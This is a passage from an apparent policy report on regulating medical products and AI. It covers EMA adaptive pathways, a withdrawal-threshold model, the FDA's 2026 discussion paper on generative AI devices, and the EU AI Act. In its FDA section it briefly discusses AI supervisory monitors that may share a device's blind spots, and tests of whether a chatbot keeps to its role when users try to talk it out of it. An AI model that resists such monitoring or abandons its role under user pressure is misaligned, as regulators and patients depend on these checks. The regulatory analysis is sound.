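| Went on to formal advice | 7 |

Two of the seven were for cancer and two for blood diseases. EMA told most of the other companies to develop their medicines in the traditional way. The pilot gave advice on how to develop medicines and did not license any, so it could not answer the most important question, which was whether companies would deliver the later evidence and accept a narrower use if the results were bad.

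Critics thought that EMA had not worked out where that evidence would come from. The plan relied partly on "real-world data" from ordinary medical care, such as patient records. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses the benefits of medicines, objected that EMA seemed to find the companies' proposals for such data meager but had offered none of its own. In a statement carried by Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016), the institute called for a pause to "rethink the whole concept". Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, complained that medicines would reach the market on the basis of substitute measures from mid-stage trials. It also cited an article in the medical journal BMJ arguing that EMA had not justified the idea scientifically or ethically.

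EMA defended adaptive pathways by saying that they created no new route to approval. A medicine would still need a positive balance of benefits and risks for the patients who would receive it, and the plan for later studies would be legally binding. The approach was only for medicines that addressed an unmet need, and EMA presented real-world data as an addition to randomized trials. In *Adaptive pathways*, the press release on its final report, the agency listed sound methods for collecting such data among the matters that needed more thought.

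That nearly concedes the critics' main point. Real-world data can reveal a rare side effect but are much worse at showing a moderate benefit, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. The FDA concluded that only a randomized, placebo-controlled trial could have kept Makena on the market, and a binding plan to collect patient records would not have been a substitute. EMA's best safeguard was limiting the first use to a small group of patients, but even this depends on doctors keeping to the approved use, which they are often free to ignore.

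### When early release makes sense

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018, revised 2021) models this choice mathematically. Each year a product is on sale, it benefits society if it is good and harms society if it is bad. Nobody knows which it is, so the regulator starts with some probability that the product is good and revises it as evidence arrives. Testing before release costs money and delays any benefit. After release, evidence continues to arrive at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, but users suffer the harm if the product is bad.

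The best policy has three thresholds. During testing, the regulator should reject the product if the probability falls to the lowest threshold and release it if the probability rises to the highest. After release, the regulator should withdraw the product if the probability falls to the middle one.

A product can therefore be worth keeping on sale even though its evidence would no longer be good enough for release. The FDA's drug center said it would never have approved Makena if it had seen both trials. In the model, that alone would not justify withdrawal, since further evidence might still show that the drug works.

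Henry and colleagues derive a formula for the withdrawal threshold. It uses odds, the chance that the product is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

odds at withdrawal = (yearly harm if bad ÷ yearly benefit if good) × *k*

The factor *k* depends on how fast people learn after release. If *r* is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, and *m* is the speed of learning, then

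*k* = (√(1 + 4*r*/*m*) − 1) ÷ (√(1 + 4*r*/*m*) + 1).

With no learning, *k* is 1, and the regulator should withdraw the product as soon as its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. With very fast learning, *k* is close to 0. For a discount rate of 5 percent, *k* is one half if a typical year on the market shifts the odds toward the truth by 2.5 percent, and one tenth if it shifts them by 50 percent. The regulator should then withdraw the product when the probability that it is good falls to:

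| Harm compared with benefit | No learning (*k* = 1) | Slow learning (*k* = 0.5) | Fast learning (*k* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 4 times | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 10 times | 91% | 83% | 50% |

In the model, better monitoring makes a regulator more patient with a doubtful product, because withdrawal is permanent and a short wait may settle the question. Makena belongs in the first column because its approval hindered a new trial, so there was little to gain by waiting.

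Whether to release a product now or test it longer depends on similar considerations. Suppose a product is 70 percent likely to be good. It brings a benefit of 100 a year if good and does harm of 400 a year if bad. Two more years of testing would show which it is, but so would one year of use, after which the regulator could remove a bad product at once. Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 0.7 × 100 × 2 = 140. Releasing now brings an expected harm of 0.3 × 400 × 1 = 120, so early release is slightly better, leaving aside the cost of the tests.

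Small changes reverse the answer. If the harm were 500 a year, the expected harm would be 150, and the regulator should wait. It should also wait if withdrawal took seven months, as it did for Pepaxto, because a bad product would then be on sale for 19 months and the expected harm would be 190. If withdrawal took 30 months, as it did for Makena, the expected harm would be 420. So the time a regulator takes to remove a bad product matters as much as the time it takes to learn that the product is bad.

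### What liability adds

So far the example has had only a regulator. A company's interests are different. Suppose it earns 40 a year from the product, whether good or bad. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

Courts can change this by making the company pay for harm. If the company receives the whole benefit of a good product, making it bear the whole harm of a bad one leads it to do what is best for society. But here it receives only 40 of the 100. If it had to bear the full loss of 400, harm would weigh ten times as much as benefit in its decisions, compared with four times as much for society. With fast learning, it would abandon the product when the probability fell to 50 percent, although society would be better off if it kept the product until the probability fell to 29 percent.

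With a smaller penalty of 200 a year, the company would lose 160 on a bad product, four times what it would gain on a good one. The company would then withdraw at the right moment. However, it would still pay for all the testing and receive less than half of the benefit, so it would give up on some promising products too soon and release others after too little testing.

Henry and colleagues conclude that the right mix of liability and regulation depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than its maker. If that share is small, society should use liability along with approval and withdrawal rules. If it is large, the law should shield the company from liability, and the regulator should set somewhat lenient standards to encourage research. American law does not follow this pattern closely. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device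 can protect its maker from lawsuits. In 2009 it ruled that approval of a drug's label does not, even though Henry and colleagues regard drugs as a leading example of products with large benefits to others.

They also find support for leniency in aircraft regulation. The US aviation regulator delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers, one of which approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own planes. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, this delegation looks like a reason for caution. The model can show that leniency is sometimes the best policy, but current practice does not show that regulators are right to be lenient.

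It also makes three assumptions that call for caution. The first is that all evidence is public, but real companies know more about their products than regulators do. The second is that the speed of learning after release is fixed, but Makena's approval slowed the research. The third is that withdrawal ends the harm immediately, which is roughly true of a weekly injection but not of a permanent change to a patient's DNA, or of an AI model whose developer cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

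## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to whatever a user enters, which makes it much harder to test than the AI devices the FDA is used to. IDx-DR takes four photographs and, if they are clear enough, gives one of two answers. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive any question in any wording, and may answer the same question differently the next day. The FDA has usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency now thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for that.

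On August 18, 2026, the FDA described some alternatives in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance or policy and proposes no changes to the rules. It leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. The agency asked 26 questions and took comments until October 19. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device center, hopes the eventual approach will be a potential model for regulators in other countries, according to the agency's press release (FDA, 2026).

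The FDA would still regulate devices, not generative AI as such. A product that uses a general-purpose language model for a medical purpose could need authorization, but the model itself would not.

### A grid for risk

Like the earlier international matrix for medical software, the proposed grid has two axes. The first is how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

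Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes where the FDA's examples fall. Four of them are:

| Function | What the software does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives information | Low |
| Advising whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain | Gives information that directs action | High |
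| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Lower than for stroke |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts autonomously | High |

The chest pain advice ranks high even though the software only provides words, because a patient having a heart attack might stay at home. Prescribing for strep throat is fully autonomous but less risky than starting stroke treatment, because a mistake would usually do less damage.

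Developers could not move a product down the grid by changing a few words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

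According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the same output may also carry a different risk when the user is a patient rather than a doctor, or a generalist rather than a specialist. Even a simple measurement can be risky if its users can't check it.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not help a developer find out whether a product is a device at all. The FDA also has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

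*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to an international standard that rates risk by the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, independence stands in for probability, because fewer people can catch a mistake when software acts alone. But independence does not measure how often the software is wrong or how many people use it. Suppose an app gives mildly harmful advice about rashes to one user in 1,000. With ten million users, it would harm 10,000 people and still be near the bottom of the grid. The FDA could correct for this by adding the expected number of users to its assessment.

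### Examining software as if it were a doctor

The FDA's main idea, which it calls a "competency-based approach", is to test a generative AI device roughly the way medicine tests doctors. Examiners cannot test a medical student on every possible case, so they test a range of skills, watch the student work with patients, and keep checking after graduation. Eglovitch notes that the agency drew on academic proposals to model AI regulation on medical training, licensing exams and supervised practice.

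The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the device through large numbers of standard tests without real patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, from which the maker would use those that suit the device:

- *Safety* has three elements. The device must recognize emergencies, stay within its intended role when users try to talk it out of it, and admit when it is unsure.
- *Clinical proficiency* has four. They cover medical knowledge, gathering and analyzing information, calculations such as doses adjusted for weight, and clear communication.
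- *Generalizability* has two. Testers check whether the device stays reliable when they rephrase a question or prolong a conversation, and whether it works equally well for people with different accents, backgrounds and levels of literacy.
- *Agentic competency* is a single element for devices that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Such a device has to notice when one of its tools fails and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

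Some of these tests penalize too much caution as well as too little. A chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but the FDA would count the needless visits as harm. The agency would also count excessive refusals as failures.

The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it. This makes sense because the maker's instructions to the model, the documents it can search and the screen design all affect the answers, so a model with excellent exam results can still be part of a bad device.

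A benchmark score can also be misleading. According to Innolitics, the FDA sees three problems with public benchmarks: the test questions may have been in the model's training data, most products may already score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble those of real patients. One remedy the agency raises is to have qualified outside organizations keep test cases secret. Secrecy seems essential when many competing makers will use the same test, since each would profit from learning the questions.

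Graders, including language models used as graders, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should decide on the requirements that determine those pass marks, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A licensing exam covers a small part of medicine, and it works partly because a person who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easy ones. A language model may solve a difficult case and then fail an easy one because of how the case is worded. The tests of generalizability therefore matter more for software than for doctors. A fault in a popular device can also affect all its users at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

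### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks cannot show how real patients and doctors will use a device. The FDA therefore suggests a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five approaches in rising order of rigor and patient exposure:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on information from past patients, with some artificial cases if real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works alongside ordinary care, but nobody uses its outputs to treat patients.
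3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers enroll patients and follow what happens when the device is part of their care. Some of these studies would be randomized trials.

Whether a device needs a prospective study would depend on its intended use, its position on the grid and the kind of data it handles.

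Old records are a poor test for a chatbot because what a patient says next depends on what the chatbot has just said. An actor can respond to the device's questions, but may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would. Virtual patients, which the FDA suggests for benchmarking, cost even less but have the same weakness. The agency asks how makers should account for differences between artificial and real data.

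The discussion paper also asks what to compare the device with when a question has no single right answer. Options include the consensus of a panel of clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. The median is an easier target, since by definition half of clinicians do better. Wilson Sonsini adds that in some cases the FDA might compare the device with what patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or no care at all. This could justify a device slightly worse than a typical doctor if it reaches people who have no doctor. The same device would do harm if patients used it instead of seeing a doctor, so the maker should have to show who its users are.

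How many test cases a device needs is another open question. A device that makes no dangerous errors in 300 conversations could still have a true error rate as high as 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations. A trial with actors or patients will rarely be that large, so makers will have to look for rare errors mainly with automated tests.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

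The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more postmarket monitoring. The FDA already does something similar for drugs through accelerated approval, and companies have a mixed record of delivering the evidence they owe after approval.

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also watch for drift in the patients, the data or the model. All three would be better than waiting for adverse event reports.

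Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and may bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers and has lobbied the FDA for this change since 2024, but its point about the limits of a single early study is sound, especially for products whose underlying model changes often.

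However, monitoring finds a problem only after it has reached patients, and rare errors are hard to find in a sample. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000. An update raises this to 3 in 1,000, so 200 more conversations a month include dangerous advice. If clinicians review 500 random conversations each month, they have a 22 percent chance of seeing no dangerous advice in the month after the update. They would need to review about 10,000 to see the increase clearly, because they would then expect to find about 30 cases instead of 10.

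Reviewers could concentrate on risky conversations, such as those that mention chest pain. Another AI system could read every conversation, and the FDA asks how it should evaluate such "supervisory agents". A supervisor built on the same foundation model as the device might overlook the same mistakes, so using a different model would be safer.

The trade-off is most reasonable where errors show up quickly and do limited harm. It would be reckless for software that starts stroke treatment on its own. The FDA should also set in advance a failure rate at which the maker must switch the device off. A company can disable software on a server within hours, but that speed is of little use if the company first spends two years arguing with the agency, as the maker of the drug Makena did.

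Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device center has been reluctant to accept this.

The law may also be an obstacle. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but the monitoring may require new authority. After release, current quality rules require new testing when the design changes, but a generative device can get worse without a design change. The FDA could write monitoring into the special controls for a new type of device. These controls bind every company that makes that type of device. That was a problem for the Pre-Cert pilot, but it would be an advantage here because patients need the same protection whichever company's chatbot they use.

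### When the supplier changes the model

Many device makers will rent a foundation model from another company, which may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract might require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available while the maker tests the new one. Innolitics has suggested running a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

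The maker would then repeat the original benchmarks on the updated device. A predetermined change control plan is one way to authorize this in advance, but such plans work better for products with few possible answers than for those that write free text. Tests of whole conversations are also hard to reuse. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* explains that a new model may reply differently, which changes what the user says next. A major update may therefore require a new study with people.

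Device makers often know little about how a supplier built its model, and the supplier may not want to tell them. The FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would let the supplier send confidential information directly to the agency. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application with the supplier's permission. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of people, along with the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates.

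The agency already keeps such files for ordinary device components and uses a similar system for drugs. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy the capsules, but the FDA needs to know what is in them. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing the information would not authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

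The analogy with capsules is weaker than it looks, because reviewers can infer a good deal about a capsule's effects in the body from its ingredients but very little about a model's answers to patients from a description of its architecture. The file would be more useful for narrower purposes. Details of the training data could help reviewers judge whether the test questions were in it. The file would also show the FDA which devices rely on a given model, so that when one maker found a fault, the agency could warn the others.

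This depends on suppliers taking part, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI company's business. Device makers could give suppliers an incentive by choosing models with a file, but only if a file made authorization quicker.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed formula

The FDA has already cleared one product with a conversational agent under the existing system. UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The agency cleared it through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models.

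The FDA's documents never mention a language model. The 510(k) summary that FDA published with the clearance letter describes two separate services, one for conversation and one for clinical calculations. The app works as follows:

1. A health professional chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for changing the dose.
2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking.
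3. The software calculates the next dose from the professional's rule. Unless the professional decides otherwise, no adjustment can exceed 20 percent.
4. The app gives the patient the new instructions. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The language model therefore collects information and passes on instructions, but does not choose the dose. UpDoc's chief executive has said the product is not an "AI doctor", Digital Health Insights reports. The clearance includes a change control plan that allows additions such as new languages and newly approved insulins. Under FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every change must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. The company cannot use the plan to let the language model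 make treatment decisions.

This design made clearance much easier. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. The FDA cleared UpDoc without any clinical testing, though the company did test whether patients and professionals could use the app safely.

A conversational agent can still cause harm even if it doesn't choose the dose. If it transcribed "one nineteen" as "one ninety", a normal blood sugar reading would become a high one, and a correct formula might then recommend too much insulin. The limit on each adjustment reduces the danger, but the published documents omit one of the most important figures for a product like this, the error rate of its voice and chat functions.

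UpDoc is also why people disagree about whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device. It appears to be a cleared device that contains generative AI, but the dosing advice at the center of the FDA's review comes from a formula. MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, written before UpDoc's announcement, also found none, though it noted that in March 2026 the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing product from RecovryAI.

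The proposed system might have treated UpDoc more strictly. Adjusting long-acting insulin is one of the FDA's examples of advice with serious consequences, and the agency would test the finished device, including its conversation. UpDoc might then have needed benchmarks and some form of clinical confirmation.

### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

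Business groups have broadly welcomed the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device by its independence and the consequences of its errors, but asks the FDA to refine the idea. It also does not want the agency to regulate software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products, discourage investment and help foreign competitors.

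Provider groups are more concerned about who is responsible when something goes wrong. They want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is fair for testing before sale, but monitoring is harder to assign to the maker alone, since the hospital usually holds the records that show whether the advice was right. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

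Industry will probably resist the proposed monitoring. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI in response to an earlier FDA request for comments, saying that existing quality rules provide robust ways to monitor products after sale. AdvaMed had also argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). If companies get the lighter testing but block the monitoring, patients will bear the extra uncertainty and get nothing in return. The FDA should therefore adopt the lighter testing and the monitoring together, or adopt neither.

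As of early November 2026, the FDA still only planned to develop a policy. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued final guidance on changes to AI devices more than five and a half years after its 2019 discussion paper on the subject. At that pace, final guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032.

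Until then, companies will learn what the FDA accepts mainly from its decisions on individual products. Change control plans developed this way. The agency authorized the first ones around 2020, before Congress passed a law on them. Individual decisions let the FDA learn from real products, but other companies and the public can follow its reasoning only if it publishes more detail than it did about UpDoc's conversational agent.

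## The EU AI Act: device-style risk tiers applied to all AI

The FDA's discussion paper covers only medical devices, but the European Union has applied the same basic idea, stricter duties for riskier products, to AI in every field. Its Artificial Intelligence Act sorts AI systems into tiers mainly by their purpose, so a program that ranks job applicants has many of the same duties as one that reads brain scans. The European Commission drafted the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. A 2026 amendment postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

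### The four tiers

Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, describe four tiers, with separate rules for general-purpose models:

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | An app for making realistic nude images of real people without their consent | Nobody may sell it or use it for this |
| High risk | A program that ranks job applicants | Detailed duties and an assessment before sale |
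| Transparency | A customer service chatbot | Users must learn that they are talking to an AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties |

The transparency tier also covers programs that generate images, sound, video or text. Their makers must mark the output in a form that other software can detect, and those with products on sale before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

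A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may be on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list includes deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first.

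A company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which the Act calls a provider, can claim an exemption from the list if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can overrule it. The developer is the first to judge whether the strict rules apply, as with American decision support software.

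The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Device makers already do much of this. The Act sets the same general requirements for all high-risk systems and leaves the details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. It has no close equivalent of the FDA's special controls, which specify what makers of retinal software must measure. Until the harmonised standards exist, a company has to work out for itself how accurate a hiring program must be.

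### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the relevant provision, sets out who does it:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in seven of the eight areas, such as hiring and education | The provider |
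| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

To assess its own system, a provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). Nobody outside the company has to see the results before the system goes on sale, though national authorities can inspect the system afterwards.

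Under American device law, products that need no review before sale are usually things like bandages, whereas the EU AI Act lets a company sell a hiring program that the law itself calls high-risk after assessing it without an outside reviewer. The high-risk label gives the company more duties but usually doesn't require outside review, so the Act is not approval regulation for most listed uses. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, but a company's own results can differ greatly from those of an independent test, as Epic's did for its sepsis model. The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for more of the listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

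European device law has long relied on notified bodies, private organizations that national authorities authorize to certify products, instead of a central agency like the FDA. A certificate from one is valid across the EU, but *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* reported in 2022 that the public could not see the bodies' reviews or even summaries of them. Under the Act's own procedure, the provider may choose its notified body, so a body known for refusing certificates could lose customers.

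The 2026 amendment gives the Commission a small role before AI systems are sold. It is responsible for outside assessments of some systems that its AI Office supervises, such as a facial recognition program from a company that also built the underlying general-purpose model, but it must have notified bodies do the assessments.

### A brain-scan program under both laws

Khan and Saeed work through an invented example, a program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspicious cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The FDA cleared a similar program, BriefCase, through the 510(k) route in 2018. In Europe, the maker would go through these steps:

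1. *Is it a device?* The maker might argue that the program only reorders a queue, since a radiologist still reads every scan. Khan and Saeed reply that a flag conveys medical information about a particular patient and that radiologists will foreseeably rely on it. Programs of this kind are already on sale in Europe as certified devices.
2. *Which device class?* European law puts diagnostic software in class IIa or higher. A missed hemorrhage can kill, so Khan and Saeed put the program toward the upper end of that range.
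3. *Which tier of the Act?* Devices in class IIa and above need a notified body, and this makes the program high-risk under the Act. Its tier therefore follows from its device class.
4. *Assessment.* A notified body examines the program under both laws in one procedure. Device law covers clinical evidence, and the Act adds requirements on matters such as data and human oversight. The maker would have to show, for instance, that its training scans include enough of the cases in which the program is least reliable.
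5. *After sale.* The maker monitors the program and reports serious incidents. It also has to decide whether each update requires a new assessment under either law.

No maker has yet had to complete the Act's part of this process, which becomes compulsory for medical devices in August 2028.

Manufacturers have complained about duplication between the Act and product law. The 2026 amendment largely removed machinery from the Act's direct reach and required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law. Medical devices remain under both laws, but the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal or better protection. This decision may matter more to device makers than the postponement, because it will determine how much the Act adds to what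 they already do.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features that only make a product more convenient or efficient, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Qualified notified bodies for devices can assess AI under the Act for now, but they must apply for a separate designation within 18 months, by late January 2028.

### When an update makes a new system

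Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a change.

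Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider set them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This exception mentions only learning systems, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system, so a provider that retrains a locked model on schedule should benefit too.

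This is the European counterpart of the American change control plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what a plan must contain. Khan and Saeed point out that it does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026) describes the EU as offering only limited advance authorization of changes. That may prove true for devices if notified bodies are cautious. The opposite problem is more likely for a hiring program, because the provider writes and approves its own limits on future changes and could make them very broad.

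Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how hard it is to classify ordinary changes. A retailer buys a program that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge employees for promotion, adds their performance reviews and has it analyze videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. Four smaller changes have no clear answer:

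- The retailer uses the program for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the program on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score needed to make the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the program with a newer one.

Much depends on what the vendor anticipated in its first assessment. The last change looks the most serious because a new model can alter every ranking, but a broad enough assessment might cover it.

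Medical software poses a further problem because device law does not define substantial modification as the AI Act does. The EU's guidance on significant changes to devices concerns older certificates during a transition period. A maker could therefore conclude that an update needs a new assessment under one law but not the other. Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment whenever retraining alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This reading is cautious, and it could discourage makers from retraining at all if it covered improvements as well as losses.

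Updating one system can also cause harm through another system that hasn't changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's maker releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms become less reliable. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should have noticed the problem. The hospital is in the best position to test the two programs together, but it may not know about the update.

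Small updates can add up to a substantial change, as they can under an American change plan. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether this has happened, while exempting routine updates from new assessments. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from lenient treatment of updates. The periodic check is still a good idea, and it would work best if the provider had to compare the current version with the one it first assessed.

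### Models without an intended purpose

In its 2021 draft, the Commission assumed that an AI system has a purpose, which determines its tier. This works for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a foundation model, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Khan and Saeed give the example of one model used in two hospital products. The products would fall into different tiers, and the model itself belongs in neither. A tool that drafts discharge letters would mainly be subject to transparency duties, but a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care would probably be a high-risk medical device.

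A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk product becomes its provider. Schnurr explains that this rule is much harder to apply when nobody deliberately chooses the high-risk use. A company might give all its employees a general assistant, which the personnel department then uses to summarize and compare applicants' résumés. If this use makes the company a provider of a high-risk system, many employers will be providers without knowing it. If it does not, the assistant can influence hiring without the safeguards that a dedicated hiring program needs. An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks on its own, could even take up a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

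Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Every provider of such a model must document it and give information to companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

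The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Training computation is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model will be used for, but it is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computation, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so it can manage this weakness if it acts quickly.

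These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, according to CMS, a law firm. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers don't need permission to release a model, whereas the American licensing proposals would require it for the most capable ones.

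Companies that build high-risk products on someone else's model need information from its supplier. Khan and Saeed warn that these companies may have no practical way to get it, particularly from suppliers outside the EU. The 2026 amendment lists what the original provider of an AI system must share with a company that turns it into a high-risk one, including the original system's known limitations and failure modes. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Another paragraph of the same article, Article 25, requires suppliers to agree in writing to provide necessary information and has no such exception. Schnurr notes that it is unclear how the two paragraphs fit together. The FDA's proposed master file for foundation models faces a similar problem, since suppliers would decide whether to take part.

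### The postponement

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* sets out the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
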